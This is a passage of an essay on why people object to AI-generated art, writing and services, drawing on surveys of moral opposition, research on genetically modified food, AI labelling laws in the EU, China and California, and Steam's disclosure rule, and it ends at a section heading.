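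A viewer who learns that a model produced a landscape in seconds can reasonably admire it less, as people did with Han van Meegeren's fake Vermeers once they learned he had forged them. But people also resented van Meegeren for lying to them, and an honest label on an AI picture avoids that deception. A viewer who only wanted a cheerful picture for the hall also hasn't lost anything. So the comparison with forgery can justify being less impressed by AI art, but it doesn't show that making AI art is wrong.

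The source matters in a different way when someone speaks from experience. The Washington Examiner's *AI isn't making art. It's selling us fake intimacy* argues that Beth's death in *Little Women* moves readers because Louisa May Alcott had lost her own sister Lizzie. That can't be the whole explanation, since many people cry over Beth without having heard of Lizzie. The argument works better for a memoir. If AI writes "I was hungry for three years in the camp" and no such person existed, the text gives readers false evidence about the world, however well it reads.

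This may also explain some of what happened in the museums. Visitors could have assumed that Jamie Kendricks had met real miners, or at least read about some, and that the AI picture showed nobody in particular. That would be a good reason to feel less for the people in the picture, but a weaker reason to give less to charity, because the people a charity helps are equally real whoever made the picture. There is a hint of the same effect in one of the creative writing experiments, described in the researchers' *Online Appendix*. The AI label lowered a story's ratings for creativity and enjoyment less if the characters were aliens, whom no author has met. However, it lowered the ratings of stories about animals about as much as those of stories about people.

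The value of an apology depends almost entirely on its source. Suppose a man forgets his wife's birthday, and a chatbot writes her a perfect apology that he signs without reading. She can agree that every sentence is beautiful and still say that he hasn't apologised. An apology is valuable because the person who did wrong has faced what he did, and better wording can't supply that. People seem to judge the sender as well as the text. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, even when the disclosure was compulsory.

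It is reasonable to care about the source of a text when its value depends on what the writer feels, as with an apology or a condolence letter from a friend. The source matters less for a condolence letter from a funeral home, since few families imagine that the director grieved. Caring who wrote a bus timetable is pointless, because it only has to be accurate. Someone who dislikes an AI-written timetable as much as an AI-written apology is therefore probably reacting to AI in general.

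### How much of the aversion comes with reasons?

People who object to AI art can usually say why. Boyd (2025), in *AI's Videogamification of Art*, adds two familiar complaints to the one about training data: that the results come close to plagiarism, and that art requires intention. These may be people's real reasons, or people may have disliked the art first and looked for reasons afterwards. One way to investigate is to test whether, across many uses of AI, people are less accepting where these reasons apply more strongly.

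Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI, with each person judging 12. For each use, participants ticked which of five descriptions applied (risky, benefits someone, dishonest, unnatural, reduces accountability), then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. The table shows five of the personal uses.

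| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Benefits someone | Dishonest | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having a romantic relationship with an AI robot | 1.89 | 42% | 11% | 26% | 97% |
| Making an AI version of yourself to interact with others after you die | 2.42 | 30% | 20% | 30% | 92% |
| Relying on AI for spiritual guidance | 3.03 | 33% | 27% | 12% | 73% |
| Making your dating profile more attractive | 3.23 | 19% | 48% | 84% | 35% |
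| Relying on AI to manage your finances | 4.25 | 79% | 44% | 1% | 7% |

People found managing money with AI much riskier than a robot romance, but also much more acceptable. For each use of AI, Eriksson and colleagues measured the percentage of people who called it risky, dishonest and so on. Together, the five percentages predicted 91.4% of the variance in average acceptability, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%.

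The 91.4% figure describes average ratings, in which individual quirks cancel out, so it doesn't show how much of any one person's aversion the reasons explain. Differences between the uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings. People may also tick "risky" because they already dislike a use. To guard against this, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the views of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, and could then predict 46.6% rather than 91.4%. They consider this a very strict test, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

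A harder problem is whether "it is unnatural" counts as a reason. For personal uses, Eriksson and colleagues' formula predicts an acceptability of 2.97 for spiritual guidance from AI, close to the actual 3.03. If nobody called it unnatural and the other percentages stayed the same, the prediction would rise to 4.13, just on the acceptable side of the scale. The predicted rating can therefore depend heavily on whether people call a use unnatural. Kass would be happy to use that word, but Nussbaum would want someone to explain it.

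Some people who tick "unnatural" could give a reason that others can discuss, such as that a robot can't love anyone back. Others might only mean that they find the idea creepy. People who accepted a use and people who rejected it agreed to some extent about which uses were unnatural, with a correlation of 0.55, so the word is more than an insult for things people already oppose. But people also tended to see little benefit in the uses they called unnatural, and the feeling may have made it harder for them to notice any.

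None of the 100 uses was making art, a gap that Ionela Bara's experiments, described in Scientific American, help to fill. She and her colleagues showed people landscapes and portraits that an image model had made in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half of the participants also read that the model had learned from a large collection of art, with descriptions that included artists' names. This half found the pictures less morally acceptable, particularly when somebody stood to gain money or acclaim from them. In a second experiment, hearing that the art had succeeded with buyers or critics didn't make it more acceptable.

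This is evidence that people's moral objections can respond to facts about how AI art is made. A paragraph about training data should have made no difference if people objected only because they dislike machines. But the paragraph may have suggested an objection to readers as well as informing them. A good follow-up would be to tell some people that the company had paid every artist and see whether they became more accepting.

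It is less clear whether the information also changed how much people liked the pictures. Bara writes in Scientific American that it didn't, but the abstract of the research paper, *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art*, reports that the pictures' aesthetic appeal also fell when money or artistic status was involved. If the abstract is right, a moral objection can make a picture less attractive, and some complaints that seem to be about content may be about its source.

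Knowing more about AI doesn't always make people more critical of it. In Eriksson's survey, people with more experience of AI found its uses somewhat more acceptable (a correlation of 0.22). This may be partly because people who approve of AI are more willing to try it. But people who use a tool also learn what it can do for them, whereas Bara's participants learned what had gone into making it. A funeral director who lets families try the letter-writing program may therefore hear fewer objections than one who explains that it was trained to console people using letters whose writers hadn't consented.

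## Would the objection remain if AI performed better?

Some families may dislike the AI-written letters a funeral director sends them. Waiting for a better model would help if they mind clumsy writing, but not if they mind a machine consoling them at all. It could make things worse if they fear letters so convincing that nobody can tell which ones are sincere. One way to find out which objection people have is to ask them to imagine that AI already does the job well.

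### Jobs people would give to a better AI

Simon Friis and James Riley, whose repugnance scores Roth cited, surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* explains that participants rated each occupation they saw twice, first for AI as it is now and then for an AI that does the job better than people and costs less. The public supported automating 30% of occupations in the first case and 58% in the second. Another 12% stayed off limits because people found automating them morally repugnant. The table gives examples of the occupations that people would not hand over even to a better AI, taken from SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026).

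| Public's view of automating the occupation | Share of the 940 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supports it with today's AI | 30% | |
| Supports it only if AI is better and cheaper | 28% | |
| Doesn't support it even then, but without strong repugnance | 30% | Nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians, bakers |
| Finds it morally repugnant | 12% | Clergy, childcare workers, funeral directors, athletes, artists |

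Friis and Riley conclude that for most occupations, resistance comes from doubts about performance, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. The public currently opposes or is unsure about automating 70% of occupations. When promised a better, cheaper AI, it supported automating 40% of those (28 percentage points). Resistance may also have fallen for some of the others, but not enough to count as support. But neither poor performance nor strong repugnance explains the occupations in the third row well, and there are more than twice as many of them as in the fourth. Perhaps people want somebody they can hold responsible for a nuclear reactor, or perhaps they didn't believe the promise.

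The repugnance scale measures how far people think that using AI for a job is inherently wrong, whatever the benefits. It covers dignity, betrayal and absolute prohibition, so a person could score high without feeling any revulsion. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* reproduces average scores of 5.86 out of 7 for childcare workers, 5.64 for marriage and family therapists and 2.54 for biostatisticians. The survey collected 23,570 ratings, which works out at ten occupations per person and about 25 people per occupation. If individual scores for an occupation have a standard deviation of 1.75 points, its average has a margin of error of about 0.7. The survey is therefore precise enough to show that people find AI more repugnant in childcare than in biostatistics, but not to show a difference between childcare and therapy.

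People object much less to AI that assists a worker. About 94% of respondents favoured using today's AI to assist workers, and nearly 96% favoured it if the AI were better. Funeral directing is one of the repugnant occupations, but the survey asked about replacing the director, and writing letters is only part of the director's job. Families who would hate a fully automated funeral home may not mind a director who uses AI to check a letter's spelling.

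Protecting the jobs the public wants to protect would help some workers more than others. Friis and Riley found that the occupations facing public resistance to automation tend to pay more and to employ disproportionately many White workers and women. They warn that this resistance could therefore increase economic and racial inequality while partly reducing gender inequality. A filing clerk whose job the public would happily automate may need protection more than a well-paid athlete does.

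"Better" is also hard to define for some of these jobs. Suppose a parishioner thinks a priest's work includes praying for her, and that a machine can't pray. She will reject an AI priest however well it preaches, and the survey will count her objection as one of principle. But she could equally say the AI fails at the most important part of the job. The difference between performance and principle is least clear in jobs like this, where people care about who is doing the work.

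People also may not notice when AI gets better. Purcell and Bonnefon's *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals* reports four experiments on AI that scores people's moral character. People's acceptance of the scoring was related to how good they expected it to be, but those expectations were distorted by the feeling that their own character was too unusual for a machine to judge. A man who feels this way may go on expecting inaccurate scores after the machine has become accurate. His objection is about quality, but better scoring won't remove it unless he believes the scoring has improved.

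Riley warns that the answers are hypothetical. He thinks people may be less comfortable with automation once it starts happening and they have more at stake.

### People who say that no benefit would change their minds

Friis and Riley compared occupations, while Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues looked more closely at the people who object. Their working paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, reports four studies. In the first, they analysed American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that AI was moralised about as much as genetically modified organisms and vaccines. Moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image model DALL-E.

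*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% of people opposed each use. Most opponents were consequence-insensitive, meaning they said they would object however large the benefits or small the risks. They also tended to think that a little of the practice was as wrong as a lot, and that it would be wrong even where everybody accepted it. The pattern may not hold for every use, since an earlier version of the paper found it in only three of four: art, companionship and legal work.

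Fewer than half of people opposed any given use, so these absolute opponents are a minority of the public. If 60% of opponents would object regardless of the consequences, they would make up about 26% of the public for a use that 44% oppose, and less than 4% for a use that 6% oppose.

Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues also found that a single factor best explained people's moral attitudes to the different uses. Someone who moralises AI art more than most people will probably also moralise AI companions and AI legal advice more than most. The researchers take this as a sign that people have a general moral sentiment about AI, rather than judging the risks and benefits of each use separately.

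This doesn't conflict with the large differences between occupations in Friis and Riley's survey. Suppose Anna is stricter than Ben about every use of AI, but both mind an AI priest more than an AI filing clerk. A single factor can describe how much stricter Anna is than Ben, while their shared ranking of the jobs depends on something else.

A single factor also doesn't show that the sentiment came before the reasons. If Anna believes that AI companies trained their models on stolen work, she has the same reason to object to AI art, AI companions and AI legal advice. The earlier version said that moral attitudes to AI come first and shape later rationalisations. The latest abstract sensibly drops that claim, since a correlation between attitudes doesn't show what caused them. It says that people who moralised AI usually gave practical justifications for opposing it, which could be rationalisations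 or what they really think.

The fourth study tested whether people act on these attitudes. The researchers invited participants back 75 or 573 days after the earlier surveys and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People who scored one standard deviation higher in moralisation used AI 42% less. If a typical participant used AI ten times, someone more moralising than about 84% of people would use it about six times.

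This is good evidence that people meant their survey answers, because they passed up a benefit, in some cases more than a year and a half later. It is weaker evidence that a moral attitude was the cause. Someone who thinks AI is morally wrong may also think it grades badly or have little practice with it, and either could explain why they used it less. A useful next test would be to show everyone that the AI's grades were accurate before they decided whether to use it.

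### The dispute over genetically modified food

The question about consequences comes from research on genetically modified (GM) food, where psychologists have argued for years about what the answers mean. Yoel Inbar worked on both topics. *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reported that 64% of a representative American sample opposed genetic modification, and that 71% of those opponents, or 45% of the whole sample, were "absolutely" opposed. The absolute opponents were more easily disgusted in general than other people, and more disgusted by the thought of eating GM food.

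A later survey found even more absolute opposition in Europe. Respondents could say that they didn't oppose genetically engineering plants and animals, or that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The table shows the results from *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019).

| Country | Did not oppose it | Opposed it absolutely | Opposed it, but not absolutely |
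|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 53% | 12% |
| Germany | 17% | 73% | 10% |
| France | 9% | 85% | 6% |

Critics doubt that so many people are indifferent to consequences. *No Absolutism Here* (Gray and Schein, 2016) reanalysed the first survey and found that even among the "absolutists", beliefs about risk and harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in moral judgements as disgust did. Edward Royzman and his colleagues similarly argue in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* that ordinary people oppose GM food because they think it is unsafe and not very useful.

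If they are right, many people may have answered a different question from the one they were asked. Suppose a mother believes GM maize causes cancer. A survey asks whether she would ban it even if the risks were minor, but she doesn't believe they are minor, and she may suspect that anyone who says so works for the seed company. She ticks "no matter how great the benefits" to show how strongly she objects. She might still change her mind if her doctor convinced her the maize was safe.

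Gray and Schein's result doesn't prove this. People who already think GM food is wrong may exaggerate its dangers, just as people who dislike a politician readily believe that he takes bribes. Beliefs about harm would then predict moral judgements well without causing them. The result is stronger evidence against disgust as the main explanation, because the disgust that Scott and colleagues emphasised added so little to the prediction.

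Fear is another possible explanation. In *What lies beneath?*, Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) separately measured how easily people are disgusted and how easily they are "creeped out" by strange and slightly abnormal events. Only the second tendency independently predicted absolute opposition to GM food. People also often call AI companions and digital copies of the dead "creepy". If such complaints come from fear of the unfamiliar, they may fade as people get used to the technology, even among those who now say that nothing could change their minds.

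The same doubts apply to AI. When people explain their views in their own words, they often talk about consequences. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) sorted people's reasons into weighing costs against benefits and following rules about what is right in itself. An AI primary school teacher attracted the largest share of rule-based reasons, at 30%, followed by an AI lawyer at 22%. Even these figures may be too high, because the paper gives "human interaction is better" as an example of a rule-based reason, and that could easily mean that children learn more from a person.

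### Refusing a trade-off can be reasonable

Even if the critics are wrong and many opponents of AI would reject it whatever its benefits, those opponents could still have reasons. Most people think a government shouldn't imprison an innocent man to calm a riot, even if the riot would do enormous damage. Their reason, that he has done nothing to deserve prison, isn't about the total amount of good and harm.

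A moral view is deontological if it holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that a deontological objection to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether the facts about AI and the psychology of moralising support it. That is a better question than whether the objection holds regardless of consequences, because answering it requires looking at the particular reason someone gives.

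An illustrator may object to AI pictures because the company trained its model on her work without asking. Better pictures wouldn't answer her objection, and may strengthen it, since she would think the company had gained even more from what it took. But if the company asked her permission and paid her, she might no longer object. A widow who thinks AI letters fake a person's attention won't be satisfied by more moving letters, but would change her mind if she learned that the director wrote hers himself. Both objections depend on facts about how the content was made rather than on its benefits.

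Surveys that vary only the benefits can't distinguish these women from someone who would object whatever the facts were. To tell them apart, researchers would need to vary the fact each objection depends on. If a man says AI art is theft, they could ask him about a model trained only on paintings its owner commissioned. If he still objects as strongly, theft probably wasn't his main reason. He may still have another, because people often have several reasons and mention the one that's easiest to explain.

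Some evidence from research on GM food suggests that absolute opponents do respond to reasons. Inbar and colleagues tried several kinds of argument on opponents and reported that their opposition responded specifically to moral counter-arguments. Someone who ignores a safety report but reconsiders after hearing an argument about whether genetic engineering amounts to "playing God" is still thinking about the issue, but safety wasn't what worried them.

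Institutions sometimes accept a fixed objection to AI without asking whether it would remain if the technology improved. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Man Granted Religious Exemption Against Using AI at Work* that David Durman, a humanist and administrator at the University of Kentucky, obtained a religious exemption from using AI in his job. An exemption like this can respect a person's conscience without endorsing his view of AI, and it restricts his colleagues much less than banning them from using AI would.

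A welfarist also can't tell from a sincere "never" how much to weigh the objection. The person wouldn't trade their principle for any benefit, but that doesn't mean they would suffer without limit if somebody broke it. A man who thinks AI funeral letters are absolutely wrong may soon forget about them, while a woman who would accept them for a good enough reason may lie awake over the one she received. A funeral director who wants to prevent distress should worry more about the woman.

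### Measuring how much improvement people want

Many surveys of moral opposition don't vary the consequences. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, asked whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, whether autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and whether using them is morally unacceptable. Someone could agree with all three because they expect such weapons to kill the wrong people. The researchers acknowledge that testing this kind of opposition would require varying factors such as performance, legality and harm to civilians in the questions.

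Alex Chan and Melisa Kurtis designed an experiment that does this in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They planned to survey about 1,500 American adults in May 2026. Half would consider autonomous weapons and half AI judges. Within each half, some would consider an AI that acts alone and others an AI whose decisions a human authorises or can overrule.

Participants first choose between the current human system and an AI system that does equally well. The researchers then improve the AI in steps of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and continue up to 100% for people who still refuse. The smallest improvement a person accepts is their switching point, and people who refuse every improvement are "never-switchers". Each participant does this separately for how well the system performs, how equally it treats people (or, for weapons, how well it protects civilians) and how much money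 it saves.

Asking about each benefit separately is much better than asking about "benefits" in general. Suppose Rosa would accept an AI judge that treated defendants 10% more equally, but wouldn't accept one to save any amount of money. She thinks saving money is the wrong kind of reason to use an AI judge, but she doesn't think using one is always wrong. A general question would classify her by whichever benefit she thought of first.

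Comparing AI judges with and without human oversight could be just as informative. If 40% of people never switched to an AI judge that acts alone, but only 10% never switched to one that a human could overrule, most of the fixed opposition would be to the lack of human oversight. A court could then address that opposition by keeping a human judge in charge. If the two figures were about the same, the opposition would be to the AI itself.

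However, not everyone who never switches will be an absolutist. Some may want an improvement of more than 100%, and others may not believe the figures, like the mother who distrusts the seed company. Chan and Kurtis can partly check this because they also ask whether a full explanation of the AI's decisions would make people more willing to accept it, and how much people trust AI companies, the government, and the courts or the military.

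The researchers also try to measure opposition with money. They set aside $100 for Stop Killer Robots in the weapons groups and for the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law in the judges groups. A participant can let a computer decide what happens to the donation, or choose to cancel, halve, keep, raise by half or double it. Participants get a bonus of 75 cents for keeping the donation, 50 cents for changing it by $50, and nothing for cancelling or doubling it.

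This is a weak test of what people would sacrifice for their principles, because the researchers will carry out the choice of only one randomly selected participant. With 1,500 participants, doubling the donation costs each person an average of a twentieth of a cent. A participant might also double the second donation because they support civil rights and have no particular view about AI judges. The task may show which side people are on, but the switching points should be a better measure of how strongly they feel. The registry entry sets out this plan but contains no results.

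### What happens to objections over time

Asking people to imagine a better AI is a substitute for observing how their attitudes change as AI improves. AI has improved enormously since 2023, yet the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about it has barely changed. If clumsy output were the main cause of their concern, that share should have fallen. But better AI could also increase concern, since accountants have more to worry about when a model can do their job.

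The longest study that followed the same people, *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), surveyed and interviewed only 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025. Eleven were professionals and six were hobbyists. The painters were resistant and defensive at first, then began using AI for practical purposes, and later reconsidered their identity as artists. Meanwhile, their concerns about copyright, authorship and insecure work grew as the tools spread.

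The number of painters who used AI is a misleading measure of whether the aversion faded, because Meng and colleagues found that other painters' adoption of AI often drove "reluctant adoption". A painter whose rivals finish twice as many illustrations a week may have to use AI to keep her clients, while still thinking that the company behind it wronged her. Four of the 17 painters had also left the study by 2024, and those who hated what was happening to their profession might have been more likely to leave. The study shows that people can start using AI while their moral objections get stronger, but not how common this is.

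Older innovations give mixed evidence too. The birth of healthy children probably helped people accept IVF, though not those who object to discarding embryos. Life insurance pays out when someone dies, as it always has, so better performance is a poor explanation for why it became respectable. More likely, people came to see a policy as a way to look after a family rather than as a bet.

The American ban on selling kidneys, by contrast, has remained even though transplants have become much safer and more successful since surgeons first attempted them. People objected to the sale for reasons other than the quality of the surgery, so better surgery gave them no reason to stop.

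Mathematicians have recently objected to AI because of what it can do. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

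The objectors know how good AI has become. Their objection would have had little force when AI couldn't solve such problems, because nobody could have used it to win a race to solve them. A model that solves twice as many will make the objection more pressing. A model that helps mathematicians understand the solutions might answer part of it, but companies would still decide whether to keep treating mathematics as a contest.

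## Can people who object avoid AI content while others use it?

The Fields medallists can't avoid AI by ignoring it, because companies are changing the field they work in. Somebody who only hates AI pictures might be able to avoid them. If she could hide them all with one tap, other people could keep enjoying them, and nobody would need to decide whose taste was better. Feinberg counted ease of avoidance for this reason, and a cheap filter did more good than a ban on the imaginary platform with 1,000 users. On a real platform, somebody first has to work out which pictures AI made, and mistakes will leave some people worse off.

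### What labelling laws require in December 2026

Labels are the mildest measure. People can see or hear a visible label, such as a caption, while a hidden mark is data in the file that only software can read. A viewer has usually seen a picture by the time she learns from a visible label that AI made it. Hidden marks could help her more, because a platform that offers a filter can use them to keep the picture out of her feed.

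The European Union requires both under Article 50 of its AI Act. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the article has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems must put hidden marks on the text, pictures, sound and video their systems generate. An amendment in July gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, a deadline that has now passed. It also delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems by a year or more, but left the rest of Article 50 on schedule.

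The EU requires visible labels on much less content. An organisation that uses AI must label deepfakes, meaning realistic pictures, sound or video that would falsely appear authentic. It must also label AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance or an editor has controlled it. A spell-check doesn't count as review. People who post deepfakes as a purely personal activity are exempt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

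China's rules go further. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, OCPL's newsletter report on the first ten months of the current rules, describes duties for everyone from model developers to users. All AI content needs a hidden mark, and content that might confuse the public also needs a visible label. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and platforms must look for undeclared AI content.

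California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It required providers to put hidden marks on AI images, video and audio, and to offer users the option of a visible label, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a law firm's summary. On 30 September, California enacted an amendment, SB 1000, that dropped the requirement to offer a visible label. Legislators say in the text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026), that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust. The amendment also removed a threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now covers small providers too, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

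| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2 August 2026 (2 December for marks from older systems) | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, amended 30 September |
| Hidden marks | Text, images, audio and video | All AI content | Images, audio and video |
| Visible labels | Deepfakes, and public-interest text that nobody reviewed | Content likely to confuse the public | Not required |
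| Must platforms check what users post? | Not under Article 50 | Yes | Large platforms, from 1 January 2027 |

The California Legislature's *AB 853*, an earlier amendment, matters for opting out because it requires platforms to detect hidden marks, which is part of building a filter for AI content.

All these laws are mainly about deception. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) describes the aim as "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation". Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports that a Chinese official has a similar interest in tracing what AI generated, who generated it and where it came from. These laws do little to help someone who dislikes an AI painting that deceives nobody.

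Labelling laws would do little for a widow who wants no AI condolence letters. In the EU, the company behind the model must put a hidden mark in the text, but the mark disappears when the funeral director prints the letter, and he needn't label a private letter himself. California's rules on marks don't cover text at all. In China, whether the letter needs a label would depend on whether it might confuse the public, which OCPL says the rules don't clearly define. The director could do more than any of these laws by asking families, on the form they already fill in, whether they object to AI letters. He would then have to write some letters himself, but could still use AI for families who don't mind.

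### Why labels go missing

China has enforced its rules the longest, so its experience is the best guide to what goes wrong. In February 2026, regulators announced that they had penalized 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). Some of the items merely lacked a label, but others were invented stories or impersonations of public figures. OCPL reports that many clearly AI-generated videos on WeChat and the social network Rednote still had no labels in early June.

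Hidden marks that identify AI content are easy to lose. A screenshot can remove one, and so can converting the file or exporting it again from an editing program. People take screenshots all the time without meaning to deceive anyone, but others remove labels on purpose, with free tools or paid services.

AI companies also have reasons to make labels optional. China lets users ask for content without a visible label if the provider keeps a record and leaves the hidden mark in place. ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina (Jimeng in China) puts visible watermarks on free users' work and lets premium users go without, so a student's harmless cartoon can carry a watermark that an advertiser can pay to avoid. Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the regulator ordered Jimeng and two other ByteDance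 services to comply with the labelling rules. The regulator's statement gave no details of the penalties.

When a mark is missing, platforms have to guess from the content whether AI was used, and they sometimes flag work by people who never used it. Writers on Rednote and Weibo complain that when they follow a popular template, platforms flag their own words as AI. Digital artists get the notice "may contain AI" so often that some livestream themselves drawing to prove they don't use it. Other people's wish to avoid AI burdens these artists, even though they work without AI, as the objectors want.

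Work made partly with AI is even harder to detect and label. OCPL cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but only 55% when AI had changed just part of a real picture. Even with a perfect detector, someone would have to decide how much AI use requires a label. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard cites an example from the EU's guidelines in which an advertisement showing a real product against an AI-generated background wouldn't count as a deepfake, as long as it doesn't mislead people about the product. That rule is sensible for shoppers who want to know what they are buying, but someone who objects to AI replacing the photographer would want a label whether or not the advertisement is misleading.

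### Steam's disclosure rule

Since January 2024, the games shop Steam has required developers to disclose AI-generated content, to inform customers before they buy. By February 2026, more than 10,000 games carried a disclosure. Bazzaz and Cooper (2026), in *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, analysed 508,192 English-language reviews to see how players responded.

They compared games that disclose AI with games that use procedural generation, in which a program builds levels or worlds from a designer's rules. Players now generally like this older technique, but when No Man's Sky launched in 2016 with 18 quintillion generated planets, players called its landscapes empty and soulless. Its developers spent years improving it, and it won an award for best ongoing game in 2025.

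| Reviews compared | Recommend games that disclose AI | Recommend games with procedural generation | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.4% | 86.3% | 17.9 |
| Paid games | 78.9% | 86.9% | 8.0 |
| Free games | 50.1% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| Unfinished games on early release | 77.8% | 85.8% | 8.0 |
| Full releases | 65.7% | 86.8% | 21.1 |
| Players with at least two hours' play | 79.5% | 91.0% | 11.5 |

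Disclosing AI use probably doesn't explain most of the 17.9-point gap. Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI games mentioned AI. Just 49.5% of those recommended the game, but leaving them out would raise the recommendation rate for AI games only from 68.4% to about 69.3%. Almost all the gap therefore comes from reviews that didn't mention AI. Some of those reviewers may have disliked the use of AI without saying so. But developers with little money or experience may be more likely both to use AI and to make weak games. Bazzaz and Cooper found that AI games did worse even after controlling for price, early release and playing time, but they didn't control for budget or skill.

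The reviews also leave out players who read the disclosure and bought something else because of it, so the gap could understate how many people avoid AI games.

Players who did discuss AI both criticized and praised it. Bazzaz and Cooper had 600 of their reviews sorted by theme. They deliberately chose 70% of these from people who didn't recommend the game, so the sample can't show how common each view is. Some players complained about extra fingers or robotic voices. Others welcomed AI that sharpened old artwork or let characters hold a conversation, and a few blamed developers for not using it to fix a bad translation.

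Opt-outs work less well for players who enjoyed a game but voted against it anyway. One called a game nearly perfect but couldn't "morally recommend" it because of some AI pictures in the scenery. Another gave a free game a thumbs down, arguing that accepting AI art would encourage big publishers to use it too. These players could have avoided AI by closing the game, but they wanted the industry to change, which a setting on the store page would not achieve.

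Steam also relies on developers to disclose AI use honestly, even though doing so may cost them sales. Players have caught developers who disclosed AI music but not AI art, and some compare a developer's current statement with archived copies of the page. Bazzaz and Cooper mention Schilke and Reimann's finding that people lose more trust in someone who is exposed by others than in someone who owns up. This encourages honesty only if exposure is likely enough. If owning up cost a developer 10% of sales and getting caught cost 40%, a developer who hid AI use would lose fewer sales on average whenever the chance of getting caught was below 25%.

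In January 2026 Steam narrowed its AI disclosure rule to content that players encounter in the finished game, leaving out tools that developers use behind the scenes. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, had argued that disclosures make no sense when nearly all future games will involve AI. He has a point about labels that would apply to every game, since they wouldn't help anyone choose. The narrower rule is more useful to people who object to AI art or voices, but it doesn't help those who object to AI-written code, which several reviewers blamed for bugs.

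A more detailed disclosure form would further help players avoid the AI content they object to. Developers currently write anything from a vague phrase to a long explanation. Bazzaz and Cooper want them to say which parts AI generated, what people did to check those parts, and why the developer used AI. A player could then avoid AI voices and still buy a game with an AI-translated menu. This would mean more work for developers, and the burden would be heavier for one person working in their spare time than for a studio with a legal department.

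### Filters and the "slop" button

Reading a label takes effort every time, but a person can set a filter once, as Pinterest allows for AI images. LinkedIn has a "Seems like AI slop" button, which users can press to flag a post after they have seen it. They may not know whether AI wrote the post, so they judge it by how it looks, and a dull post by a person may look worse than a good one by a chatbot. The button therefore suits people who dislike dull posts, but those who object to AI itself will still see plenty of well-written AI content.

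The harm such clicks can do depends on how the platform uses them. If they affect only the feed of the person who pressed the button, the accountant loses one reader when someone makes a mistake. If they make the post less visible to everybody, he could lose most of his audience because of a few annoyed colleagues, and he might never find out why.

Automatic AI filters have to trade the interests of people avoiding AI pictures against those of people whose own work the filter hides by mistake. Suppose a site has 10,000 pictures, 2,000 of them made by AI, and consider two filters with hypothetical error rates. A strict filter that catches 90% of the AI pictures and hides 5% of the human ones would miss 200 AI pictures and hide 400 human ones. A lenient filter that catches 60% and hides 1% would miss 800 AI pictures and hide 80 human ones.

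| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| AI pictures hidden | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Human pictures wrongly hidden | 400 | 80 |
| AI pictures among those still visible | 200 of 7,800 (2.6%) | 800 of 8,720 (9.2%) |

Objectors would choose the strict filter, while human artists would choose the lenient one. Letting each user pick a setting reduces this conflict, because a wrongly flagged artist then loses only the viewers who chose the strict filter. If the site used the same detector to delete pictures, all 400 wrongly flagged artists would lose all their viewers, so an error rate that is tolerable in a filter can be unfair in a ban.

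Filters may also become more selective. From 2029, California will require the hidden marks in AI content to record whether the system that made it is mainly assistive technology. A filter could then let through a video in which a man who has lost his voice speaks with a synthetic one. Many people who dislike AI videos would probably want that.

### Separate spaces and community bans

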